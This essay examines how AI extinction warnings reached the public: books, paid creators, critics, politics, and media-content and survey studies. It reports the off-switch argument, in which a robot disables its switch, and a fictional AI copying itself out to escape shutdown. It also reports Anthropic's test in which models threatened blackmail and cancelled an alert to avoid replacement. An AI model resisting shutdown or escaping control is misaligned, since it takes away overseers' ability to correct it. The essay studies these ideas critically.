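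Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, aimed for the largest audience yet with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published on September 16, 2025. In his LessWrong announcement, *Eliezer and I wrote a book* (2025), Soares hoped that public figures would start to discuss the danger openly instead of "in hushed tones." Kuran and Sunstein had described how such silence hides the number of people who share a belief. A later post, *New endorsements for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggested that more people might be willing to endorse the warning publicly than its author had thought. Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair, endorsed the book. The blog Bayesian Investor quotes an account in which, of seven national security professionals approached, five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time.

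MIRI's supporters organized a preorder campaign. Preorders influence how many copies a publisher prints and how many a store stocks, and they count toward first-week sales, when a book has its best chance of reaching a bestseller list. One LessWrong reader asked why the authors would wait four months to release a finished book if the threat was imminent. A MIRI employee replied that publishers seldom move faster and that a self-published book would reach far fewer people. The book entered the *New York Times* lists at number seven in combined print and e-book nonfiction and number eight in hardcover nonfiction, according to the LessWrong post *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. Because the campaign concentrated supporters' purchases in one week, these positions partly reflect how well the supporters were organized, and they don't show how many people new to the subject read the book.

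Soares said in the comments on *Eliezer and I wrote a book* that the authors had tested drafts mostly on people who knew nothing about the subject. They put replies to informed skeptics in online supplements. One commenter worried that writing for outsiders would produce eloquent allegories but no explanation that could convince specialists, whose support the authors would need for a treaty.

The documentary *The AI Doc* opened in cinemas in March 2026. Its trailer had 5.8 million YouTube views by April, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, but trailer views are a poor measure of how many people saw the film.

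### One argument in three forms

All these works rely on the claim that a capable AI system would resist being shut down. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version in a 2008 paper, *The Basic AI Drives*. A system with almost any goal has a reason to stay on, because it can't pursue the goal once it is off. A chess machine, for example, could resist shutdown without fearing death if it worked out that it can't win games while it is off.

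Researchers later looked for conditions under which the argument fails. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagined a robot that wants to do what a person wants but is unsure what that is. It can carry out its plan, switch itself off, or let the person decide whether to switch it off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot thinks its plan has an 80 percent chance of gaining the person 10 points and a 20 percent chance of losing them 20. The person knows whether the plan is good and will switch the robot off only if the plan is bad.

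| The robot's choice | Value if it is unsure | Value if it is certain the plan is worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Carry out the plan regardless | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 | 10 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Let the person decide | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 | 10 |

The unsure robot does best by leaving the switch alone, because the person will stop it only when it is about to do harm. In general, if *u* is the unknown value of the plan and E stands for the average over the robot's beliefs, then

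E[max(*u*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*u*], 0)

The left side is the value of letting the person decide, and the right side is the value of the better of the other two choices. A robot that is certain gains nothing from the switch. If it also thinks the person makes the wrong choice one time in ten, letting the person decide is worth only 9, and the robot does better by disabling the switch. The unsure robot would still defer to such a person, because deferring is worth 6.8 and carrying on is worth only 4. Whether a capable system resists shutdown therefore depends on its goals and on how sure it is of them.

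The bestsellers kept the conclusion but dropped most of the conditions. Bostrom's was more careful, since he claimed only that self-preservation would be useful for a wide range of goals and situations. Yudkowsky and Soares were far more certain. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, lists their explicit premises: a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to, it would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect, and every existing plan to prevent this is doomed. Much of the book's explanation comes through parables and a long story about a fictional AI called Sable, which copies itself out of its maker's computers before anyone realizes there is something to shut down.

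On Fridman's podcast, Yudkowsky asked the host to put himself in the machine's place by imagining that he was shut in a box on an alien world, connected to the aliens' internet and thinking much faster than they could. They then discussed how he might get out. The scenario is vivid and takes a minute to explain, but listeners will attribute their own desire for freedom to the machine, and Omohundro's argument does not need that desire. A skeptic who answers that machines have no survival instinct will then wrongly believe that he has refuted the theory, because his objection applies only to the illustration.

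These omissions are less serious than Sagan's failure to mention the smoke assumptions in his *Parade* article. No one has a reliable method for giving a trained system the kind of uncertainty that Hadfield-Menell's robot has, so a popular author can reasonably doubt that real systems will have it. But readers of the bestseller or listeners to the podcast would not learn that researchers had found an exception, or that much of the technical disagreement is about whether engineers could build such a system.

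### Paid creators

By 2025 some AI safety groups had concluded that they had plenty of research but too few people who could explain it. Jeffrey Ladish, who left Anthropic in 2022 and founded the nonprofit Palisade Research, told an audience of video creators in Berkeley that ordinary people do not know the field's vocabulary. He had learned to use "I think we might all die" to start conversations in bars and airports.

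Groups began to pay established creators because those creators could reach far more people. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that all the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. A single paid collaboration with another channel drew 1.6 million, and an episode of Hank Green's *SciShow* that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million. Sponsored creators do not always share the sponsor's view, and Green leans toward thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us." View counts do not measure how long people watched or whether they changed their minds.

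FLI has funded 30 projects through its *Digital Media Accelerator*, which supports creators who cover AI and has a planned budget of $100,000 a month, according to its application form. In May 2026 FLI listed a separate $250,000 grant, the *AI Narrative Project*, to bring AI safety into mass media storytelling. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week program in the San Francisco area, chose 11 creators from more than 150 applicants, according to *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, a post by one of its founders. During the program, fellows had to devote 60 percent of their content to AI's effects on society, which could cover jobs as well as catastrophe. One fellow, Janet Oganah, posts about AI mainly in relation to work, and her audience is about 70 percent women.

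The best-known example of how creators package research is a video by Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel *Species*, about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested that it could resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. He says the video flopped until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder," after which it reached 10 million views. He took the word from a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, most likely a test in which many models canceled an emergency alert that would have saved a fictional executive trapped in a dangerously overheated room. Anthropic's researchers warned that the scenario was highly contrived. "Murder" has some basis in the paper, but a person who saw only the video's title would not know that no one was in danger.

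Spartz's story is also weak evidence that the word caused the video's success. He compared one video before and after a change, and YouTube could have started recommending it later for other reasons. Still, creators who believe the story have a reason to choose the harsher word.

### What the critics say

The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that most AI experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims that AI poses an imminent danger to humanity. These experts think the forecasts overestimate existing technology and underestimate the complexity of the real world. The newspaper cites no survey for "most." In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the median AI researcher gave a 5 percent chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. A researcher can hold that view and still reject claims that the danger is imminent, so this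 divided field may include both ControlAI's "top experts" and the newspaper's "most AI experts."

Some critics focus on the quality of the evidence. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who run a company that works on automating jobs, called their reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book "Unfalsifiable stories of doom." They wrote that, given the book's title, one would expect it to be full of evidence. They have a business interest in the answer, but readers without one have made related points. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review by Kraus (2025), summarizes the objection in its title. Bayesian Investor, who preordered the book and thought it came close to proposing the right policies, found its title greatly overconfident.

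Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who cofounded Google's deep learning team and now invests in AI companies, objects mainly to the campaign's methods. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Ng (2026) says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He is more concerned about groups that survey the public to find the messages that turn people against AI. He cites a British study in which warnings of extinction largely failed, while warnings about environmental damage and AI in warfare did better. He also accuses large AI companies of exaggerating the danger to block free, openly available models that compete with theirs. He draws his main analogy to nuclear power, where, in his account, oil companies stoked public fear and the resulting limits on nuclear plants led to millions of early deaths from air pollution.

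Message testing is a reason to distrust a campaigner's choice of topic, but it doesn't show whether the topic is a real danger, as Ng acknowledges for warfare and jobs. His stronger point, about nuclear power, is that a warning can do harm by delaying something useful. Popular accounts of AI risk seldom estimate that harm.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's negative view of AI. The British study is evidence against this, because if warnings of extinction mostly fail to move people, they are unlikely to be the main source of the hostility. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) attributes Americans' pessimism about AI generally to more immediate concerns, such as automation at work and harm to human relationships. Platformer adds that the industry's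 leaders spent a decade describing AI in existential terms and so partly created the public's dislike of it.

People within the safety movement and in neighboring fields also criticize it. Kokotajlo thinks many of its members are too close to AI companies and too reluctant to propose measures that would hurt those companies. Merve Hickok, who heads a nonprofit that promotes fairness and accountability in AI, says the money flowing to both sides has polarized the field, and that policymakers now treat AI safety as something to embrace or resist while neglecting civil rights.

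### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On April 10, 2026, according to federal charges, a 20-year-old man threw a firebomb at Altman's house in San Francisco and then tried to set fire to OpenAI's headquarters. No one was hurt. Officials said he was carrying a document that described a plan to kill Altman and referred to humanity's "impending extinction" by AI. A Substack account in his name had discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

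Some officials and executives blamed the people who had spread warnings about AI risk. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the doomers "need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite." Chris Lehane of OpenAI called some of the conversation about AI irresponsible and said such ideas "do have consequences" (Angelo, 2026, *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’*). He also criticized the opposite extreme, people who promise a life of leisure in beachside homes.

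Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, made the most developed case that AI risk warnings can radicalize young and anxious people, even if no one ever calls for violence. She told Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, that when prominent people keep insisting that extinction is imminent, no one should be surprised if a follower takes extreme action. As an earlier warning sign, she pointed to an incident in November 2025, when OpenAI told staff to shelter in place after callers reported that a cofounder of the protest group Stop AI was threatening to murder people at the company's offices.

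The groups denied responsibility. FLI condemned the attack the same day, in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). Pause AI, which campaigns to halt the most advanced AI development, said the suspect had posted 34 messages on its public server in two years, none explicitly calling for violence. Stop AI said he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, was firmly told it would, and stopped posting. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against treating groups that want regulation as violent. He thought ignoring their concerns could feed extremism at the margins.

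Yudkowsky replied that violence could not achieve the ban on superintelligence that the warning calls for, because the ban would have to hold everywhere. If one executive or company disappeared, others would buy the same chips and continue. He also argued that a claim does not become false because someone might use it to justify violence. Both points are sound, but neither answers Weiss-Blatt, who was talking about what frightened people do, even when it is irrational. Agustín Covarrubias, who helps run a nonprofit that recruits people to work on AI risk, rejected the blame but conceded that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as a justification for extreme action. He said the movement must work actively to prevent this.

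If the charges are accurate, fear of extinction was probably part of the suspect's motive. One case cannot show how often warnings of extinction lead to violence, and opposition to AI has also led to violence without them. Days earlier, someone fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis councilman who had supported a local data center, leaving a note that read "No data centers."

### The industry's counter-campaign

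The AI industry's political spending is much larger than the safety groups' budget for creators. Fortune (2025) reported that Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, launched in August 2025 with $100 million to support politicians friendly to AI. Super PACs are American campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The network's donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. By comparison, FLI planned to spend $100,000 a month on creators, or $1.2 million a year.

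An offshoot, Build American AI, handles issue advertising. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) described a multimillion-dollar campaign for federal rules in place of state ones. The group then promoted a list of more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. According to Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*, it gathered them mainly through ads that cost between $500,000 and $600,000, or a little over a dollar a name. The ads asked people to help the American AI industry "beat China" and keep jobs at home, and mostly avoided the subject of extinction rather than arguing that it was impossible.

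Supporters of AI regulation have faced a similar charge. Humans First, a campaign for AI regulation aimed at conservatives, grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety. The center's early funding came from a foundation backed by Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) reports that some allies of President Trump therefore wondered if the campaign was "astroturf," a fake grassroots movement. The campaign's leader, the Trump supporter Amy Kremer, replied that it had separated from the center before she joined and had taken no money from Moskovitz.

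The AI industry is also divided. Public First, a rival network of super PACs that supports stronger safeguards, has significant backing from Anthropic, though *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that the company barred the use of its donations for elections. The two networks' largest fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June 2026, over Alex Bores, a coauthor of the state's AI safety law. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge gives a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million. Bores lost despite having more outside money on his side, and the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

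AI super PACs on both sides spent $79 million on congressional races in 2026, according to Stan. A larger figure also in circulation, $250 million, comes from *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) and includes $170 million from the cryptocurrency industry. By late October, only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Observers told Sledge that the groups had realized how unpopular AI had become, largely because of data centers and jobs. The same month, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

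### The three cases side by side

Sagan became the public face of the warning about nuclear winter, and Hansen of the warning about climate change. Both warnings came from computer models. Many people have publicized the warning about AI, including the heads of companies that build it, but there has never been a body like the IPCC to state what experts agree on. The nearest equivalent is the *International AI Safety Report*, in which Bengio and colleagues describe the disagreement about extinction but do not resolve it.

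| | Nuclear winter | Climate change | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which came first | A 1982 paper on smoke, but *Parade* carried the main findings almost eight weeks before *Science* | Technical work, by decades | Forum posts and philosophy papers, then bestsellers; much of the experimental work came later |
| Who carried it | Sagan, with a public relations firm | Hansen, senators, later Gore | Bostrom, Musk, Yudkowsky, company heads, paid creators |
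| What popular versions dropped | Milder cases, the smoke assumptions, the larger war behind the extinction claim | The difference between detecting a trend and knowing its cause; the caveat about the drought | Conditions under which a system would accept shutdown; uncertainty about dates; the artificial setting of experiments |
| Who replied | Physicists, other climate modelers, the Pentagon | Some colleagues, the Marshall Institute, fossil fuel companies | Ng and other AI experts, Sacks, super PACs with industry funding |
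| Consensus body | None; occasional reviews by the National Academies | The IPCC, from 1988 | None comparable to the IPCC; an international report that records disagreement |

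## Counts of news coverage and of scientists' output

Researchers use content analysis to find out what newspapers usually print about a danger, because famous articles and bestsellers are poor guides to typical coverage. In this method, people or software sort a large number of articles into categories by fixed rules.

### How content analysis works

Researchers first choose the newspapers, dates and search terms. If the search finds too many articles to read, they draw a sample, at random or by taking, say, every sixth article. Coders then classify each article using a codebook, which defines the categories and gives examples. To check that the results do not depend on one person's judgment, two coders read the same articles separately and compare their answers.

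Simple agreement can be misleading, because two coders who guessed would also agree some of the time. Measures such as Scott's pi and Krippendorff's alpha correct for this. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Scott's pi is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For example, McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021), in *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat*, classified 4,856 newspaper articles that mentioned climate change. About 49.4 percent treated humans as the main cause, 45.2 percent did not discuss the cause, 3.1 percent gave human and natural causes equal weight, and 2.3 percent dismissed the human role. Two coders who assigned these labels at random, in these proportions, would agree on about 45 percent of articles:

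0.494² + 0.452² + 0.031² + 0.023² ≈ 0.45

The real coders agreed on 89.6 percent, so

(0.896 − 0.45) ÷ (1 − 0.45) ≈ 0.81

That is a good score, but much of the agreement may come from the easy decision of whether an article discusses the cause at all. If the coders disagreed at the same rate throughout, they initially disagreed about some 500 articles, nearly twice the 263 they finally placed in the two smallest categories. The figures for those categories therefore depend heavily on how the team settled its disagreements.

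### Balanced reporting on climate change

The best-known count of climate coverage is Boykoff and Boykoff's *Balance as bias* (2004). They searched four leading American newspapers for news articles about global warming from 1988 to 2002, found 3,543, and read every sixth one. In a pilot test, the two coders agreed 93 percent of the time, a figure not corrected for chance agreement. Of the 340 articles that discussed whether humans were warming the planet, 53 percent were balanced, meaning that they gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute and the view that natural changes explain all of the warming.

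Balance is a normal rule of political journalism, and it also helps reporters who lack the time or training to check a scientific claim. But when nearly all specialists agree, giving both sides equal space makes a small group of doubters look like half the field. Boykoff and Boykoff called this an informational bias and did not accuse reporters of favoring a party.

In 1988 and 1989, most articles emphasized the human contribution. Balanced articles became the norm in 1990. By then, a small group of skeptics had become regular sources, and reporters were quoting officials more often than scientists. The Marshall Institute and the Global Climate Coalition had started their campaigns in 1989, which fits the view that organized doubt changed the coverage. However, the Bush administration was also resisting emissions limits then, and reporters would have covered its arguments even without those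 campaigns.

The study's standard of accuracy was the view of the IPCC and similar bodies. This standard is least convincing for the early 1990s, before the IPCC claimed to have detected human influence on the climate. A balanced article from 1991 could have been a fair account of whether humans were influencing the climate. That justification no longer applied in 2002, when a significant share of coverage was still balanced.

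Boykoff and Boykoff also classified 78 percent of articles about how to respond to warming as balanced between urgent, mandatory measures and cautious, voluntary ones, and they counted that balance as bias too. A blog post, *Boykoff Revisited* (2008), objected that they had confused what the science says with what governments ought to do. The objection is sound, because scientists can estimate how much warming a ton of carbon dioxide causes but have no special authority on how much voters should pay to prevent it.

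An earlier post on the same blog, *The Media and Climate Change* (2005), pointed out that polls repeatedly found strong public acceptance of the scientific consensus during these years. Boykoff and Boykoff concluded that balanced coverage gave the US government room to delay action. But they counted articles without studying readers, so they could not tell whether the coverage persuaded anyone.

Later counts found much less balance. In *Flogging a dead norm* (2007), Maxwell Boykoff reported that American newspaper coverage still differed significantly from the scientific consensus in 2003 and 2004 but less so in 2005 and 2006, while British coverage showed no major difference. McAllister, Boykoff and colleagues then studied coverage from 2005 to 2019.

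| | Boykoff and Boykoff | McAllister and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Newspapers | 4 in the United States | 17 in five English-speaking countries |
| Years | 1988–2002 | 2005–2019 |
| Articles that discussed the cause | 340 | 2,662 |
| Mainly or only the human cause | 41% | 90% |
| Balanced | 53% | 6% |
| Mainly doubt | 6% | 4% |

The two studies are not fully comparable, because the later one included editorials and letters and left out *The Wall Street Journal* and the *Los Angeles Times*. But in the two newspapers that both covered, *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*, the share of balanced articles had fallen to 7 and 4 percent. The differences in method are unlikely to explain such a large drop. Even so, researchers cited the 2004 study more than 800 times between 2016 and 2021, often as evidence about current coverage.

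Accuracy was lowest in 2010 (82 percent), just after the hacked emails and the Copenhagen summit, and highest in 2015 (96 percent). It also varied by newspaper. Only 71 percent of relevant articles in Canada's conservative *National Post* presented the consensus view, compared with 97 percent in the *Toronto Star*. Newspapers can also favor one side by choosing what to cover. McAllister and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis of three American newspapers, in which press releases opposing climate action received about twice as much coverage as those supporting it.

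### How often doubters appear

Another method is to count people instead of arguments. *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility* (Petersen, Vincent and Westerling, 2019) compared 386 prominent contrarians, people who publicly reject mainstream climate science, with the 386 most cited climate scientists by searching for their names in about 100,000 English-language media articles, including blogs. Because many of the contrarians were politicians or business people, the paper repeated the comparison with the 224 who had published research in the field and the 224 most cited scientists.

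| People compared | Outlets | Articles with contrarians | Articles with scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 386 in each group | All | 26,072 | 17,530 |
| 386 in each group | 30 mainstream | 2,482 | 2,463 |
| 224 in each group | All | 16,670 | 15,896 |
| 224 in each group | 30 mainstream | 1,619 | 2,235 |

The study's main finding, that contrarians appeared in 49 percent more articles than scientists, comes from the first row. In mainstream outlets the two groups were almost equal, and when only published researchers are counted, the scientists led by 38 percent in those outlets. That lead is still small compared with the difference in expertise as measured by citations, since other researchers had cited the 224 scientists' work more than seven times as often as the contrarians' work.

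Petersen and colleagues chose the groups in a way that favors the contrarians. They took many of the contrarians' names from a website that profiles people known for publicly disputing climate science, but chose the scientists for their citations, whether or not they ever spoke to a reporter. They also counted all appearances equally, so an article that quotes a contrarian to refute him counts as much as one that presents him as an authority. By the 2010s, many journalists were putting quotations from contrarians in a critical context. The study therefore shows that contrarians were easy to find in the media, particularly outside the mainstream, but not that most of the articles supported them.

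### AI risks in the news

Two counts from 2025 indicate how much AI news concerned extinction. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) reports the larger one. The researchers collected English-language news articles about AI from January 2022 to October 2024 and retrieved the text of 42,853. OpenAI's GPT-4o found at least one harm or risk of harm in 16,312 of these, from 27 countries, and briefly summarized each. Two of the researchers classified 1,060 summaries by hand, agreeing closely (alpha = 0.97), and compared GPT-4o's classifications with theirs.

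GPT-4o did only moderately well, with an average F1 score of 0.60 out of 1. F1 combines recall, the share of true cases that the model finds, with precision, the share of its picks that are correct. The researchers therefore reported only the six categories in which recall was at least 0.7, although precision in some of these was little better than 0.6. To see what such errors do, suppose that 100 summaries really concern extinction. With a recall of 0.7, the model finds 70 of them. If its precision is 0.63, those 70 are 63 percent of its picks, so it picks

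70 ÷ 0.63 ≈ 111

The total is roughly right, but 41 of the 111 summaries are in the wrong category. Such errors matter more when researchers compare small groups of articles, because the model may make more of them in one group than in another.

| Kind of risk | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and bias | 32.9% |
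| Cognitive, such as over-reliance and mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as abusive or violent material | 8.3% |
| Existential, such as extinction and loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

An article could report several kinds of risk. About 1,180 articles, or 3 percent of all the AI articles that the researchers retrieved, reported existential risk. Extinction was a minor theme of AI news even though the period included the open letters of 2023 and Yudkowsky's article in TIME. If agenda setting works as McCombs and Shaw proposed, this coverage should have drawn attention to AI mainly as a problem of jobs, deception and rights.

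Outlets that a media-rating website places on the right mentioned existential risk in 9.1 percent of articles, compared with 6.8 percent for outlets on the left. The right-leaning outlets mentioned environmental harm less often, in 0.7 percent of articles compared with 2.4 percent.

The second study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), covered 12,385 articles from six countries and used a different list of seven risks. GPT-4o matched the human coders much better this time, with an F1 of 0.90 on a test sample of 300. Socioeconomic and environmental harms were the most common in the United States, where they appeared in 37 percent of articles, while malicious use was slightly ahead in Britain, at 38 percent. The study also compared American outlets by political leaning.

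| Kind of risk | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Malicious use | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Left-leaning and right-leaning outlets could devote similar percentages of their articles to a category while making opposite complaints. In the discrimination category, left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage software that turned down applicants of color, while right-leaning outlets reported on chatbots biased against conservatives. Extinction came under system safety, failures and limitations, a category that accounted for 20 percent of American articles but also included ordinary unreliability. In that category, right-leaning outlets focused on catastrophe and loss of control, and left-leaning outlets on weak safeguards.

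The right-leaning figures rest on only about 460 articles. They show that the outlets differed in emphasis but did not give opposite answers to the same question. That difference could become polarization if the parties adopt it. The two studies share authors, a news database and a period, so they do not independently confirm each other. Both leave out podcasts, speeches in legislatures and most paywalled articles. Their coverage data end in October 2024, before *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* were published, so they cannot show whether those works changed the coverage.

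### Did extinction risk crowd out present harms?

In 2023 several critics argued that talk of extinction drew attention away from harms AI was already causing. Meredith Whittaker, a critic of the technology industry, called it a "ghost story" that was hijacking attention from the problems regulation needs to solve. Late that year an AI governance researcher, who was closer to the people worried about extinction, checked the claim against records of searches, funding and policy.

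The search test used Google data from January 2022 onward and was meant to separate interest in extinction risk from interest in AI generally. When searches about extinction risk rose by one standard deviation (a typical fluctuation), searches about copyright were 0.3 standard deviations lower than the model would otherwise predict. Searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, were 0.3 higher. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Searches for "AI ethics" were 0.1 lower, but total searches for both AI ethics and copyright rose after spring 2023.

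Funding for work on present harms did not fall either. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021 and a three-year grant of $1.33 million in August 2023, an increase from about $114,000 to $443,000 a year. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. Policy attention to these harms was mixed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as catastrophic risks, but at Britain's AI Safety Summit the next month, three of the four roundtables on risk concerned subjects related to extinction.

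These records are evidence against a large, immediate diversion of attention or money. They can't rule out a smaller one, because ChatGPT had increased interest in every aspect of AI, and present harms might have received even more attention or money without the talk of extinction. Foundations also take months to decide on grants, so some of the 2023 awards may reflect earlier priorities. Experimenters have since tested the distraction claim directly on individual readers.

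### Do scientists who address the public do worse research?

Counts can also test the "Sagan effect," the common belief that scientists who are well known to the public do poorer academic work than colleagues who stay out of public debate. The National Academies' *The Case for the Science Popularizer* (2024) quotes this definition from the neuroscientist Susana Martinez-Conde. The belief could be accurate, or it could be a prejudice that harms good scientists' careers. It was not accurate for Sagan himself, who published about one scientific paper a month.

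*Scientists who engage with society perform better academically* (Jensen, Rouquier and colleagues, 2008) tested both possibilities at the CNRS, France's national research organization. Its scientists report each year on their public talks, press interviews and similar activities. The researchers matched the reports for 2004 to 2006 with reliable publication records for 3,659 people. Those who had done any popularization published 2.38 papers a year, compared with an overall average of 2.28.

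The popularizers' papers also had more influence, according to a measure based on the h-index. A scientist has an h-index of 20 if 20 of her papers have at least 20 citations each. Because the index grows with age, Jensen and colleagues divided it by career length. Popularizers scored higher on average in all five fields, though in chemistry and engineering the difference could easily have been chance. In the life sciences, for example, popularizers averaged 0.81 and other scientists 0.75. Among the top sixth of scientists by this measure, 44 percent had popularized their work, compared with 37 percent of the rest. Yet popularization had almost no effect on careers, good or bad.

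The results contradict the idea that popularizers are failed researchers, but they do not show that popularizing improves research. The difference in output is about one extra paper every ten years, and journalists and schools may simply invite scientists who are already successful. Most of the activity was also modest. Only 4 percent of CNRS scientists reported ten or more activities over three years, and a talk at a school is very different from announcing a global catastrophe on television. These averages could hide a penalty for the few scientists who become famous or alarm the public.

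The evidence for such a penalty comes mainly from scientists' own accounts. *Understanding high-achieving publicly engaged scientists' commitment to engage* (2022) describes the physicist Sean Carroll, who was denied tenure after doing public work. He later advised colleagues that universities tolerate hobbies such as skydiving better than those that resemble academic work, such as popular writing. In *Scientists Should Speak Out More*, a Scientific American article she co-wrote, Martinez-Conde recalls a department head complaining that her public work had overshadowed a "stellar" year of research. The article concludes from the few existing studies that the Sagan effect is still a problem.

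Scientists with a grievance are more likely to publish such accounts than those whose colleagues never minded, and a tenure committee may have had other reasons for its decision. Interviews with American biologists and physicists in *How Academic Biologists and Physicists View Science Outreach* suggest that universities neglect public work more than they punish it. The scientists said universities reward it very little, especially in tenure decisions, and 19 percent called for more recognition of it. This agrees with the French finding that popularization had almost no effect on careers. In Spain, 65 percent of researchers in one study reported some benefit from publicity for their results, most often that colleagues learned of their work.

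## Randomized experiments on warnings and on those who give them

Researchers can measure a warning's effect on its readers by randomly assigning who sees it, but not by counting articles.

### Randomizing the news

Most such experiments take place inside a survey. Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White used real news coverage in theirs, after five years of negotiation with 48 mostly small American outlets. For each trial, they chose a broad policy area, such as jobs or immigration, and about three outlets willing to write about it. They picked two weeks in which they expected similar news and flipped a coin to decide which week the outlets would publish. They ran 35 trials and compared Twitter posts from the weeks when the outlets published with posts from the weeks when they did not.

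Publication led to 13,166 more posts on the policy area over the week, an increase that King and his coauthors put at 62.7 percent. It is easy to misread that percentage, because it compares a week's extra posts with a single day's normal volume:

13,166 ÷ 0.627 ≈ 21,000 posts on a normal day

13,166 ÷ (6 × 21,000) ≈ 0.10

Discussion was therefore about 10 percent above normal over the six days they tracked. The increase was largest on the first day, at 19.4 percent. This is still a large effect for about three articles from small outlets. The effect was similar among Democrats, Republicans and people with no party.

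The experiment supports part of agenda-setting theory, because news coverage did change what people talked about. But people who post about politics on Twitter are not typical of the public, and a post about immigration does not show that its writer now considers immigration more important than housing. Harvard University also reported that the articles could shift the balance of opinion in the posts by several percentage points. That could happen without anyone changing their mind if the articles mainly prompted people who already agreed with them to post.

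Larger outlets do not necessarily have larger effects. In *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, Anand, King and colleagues (2025) worked with a major outlet on four experiments, on subjects including crime and the economy, and found only limited influence.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In June 2023 *Nature*'s editors urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today." The article *Big bang, low bar* notes that *The Washington Post* ran a similarly dismissive piece a week later. The objection depends on the assumption that attention is limited, so readers, officials and donors who focus on a speculative catastrophe have less left for present harms. Some critics add that the focus on catastrophe suits technology companies, which would rather discuss the distant future than their current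 products.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on the public in three experiments with a total of 10,800 people. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group saw five headlines, each with an opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups saw five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups' reading would differ in topic but not in style.

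Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various harms, how likely the harms are within ten years, and how serious they would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed these ratings.

| Rating | Scale | Experiment | Change | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | 1–5 | February | +0.28 | Yes |
| | 1–5 | June | +0.25 | Yes |
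| | 1–10 | June | +0.31 | No |
| AI can cause immediate harm | 1–5 | February | +0.18 | Yes |
| | 1–5 | June | +0.12 | No |
| Immediate harms are likely | 1–10 | May | +0.36 | No |
| | 1–10 | June | +0.07 | No |
| Immediate harms would be serious | 1–10 | May | −0.42 | Borderline |
| | 1–10 | June | +0.11 | No |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5 percent threshold, three or four of them would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

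The headlines raised people's worry about extinction by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Only one rating of immediate harms fell noticeably, in May, and the larger June experiment did not reproduce that drop. Most of the others rose slightly. If the distraction objection were right about the public, these ratings should have fallen. Participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing, and more likely to cause, immediate harms than existential ones.

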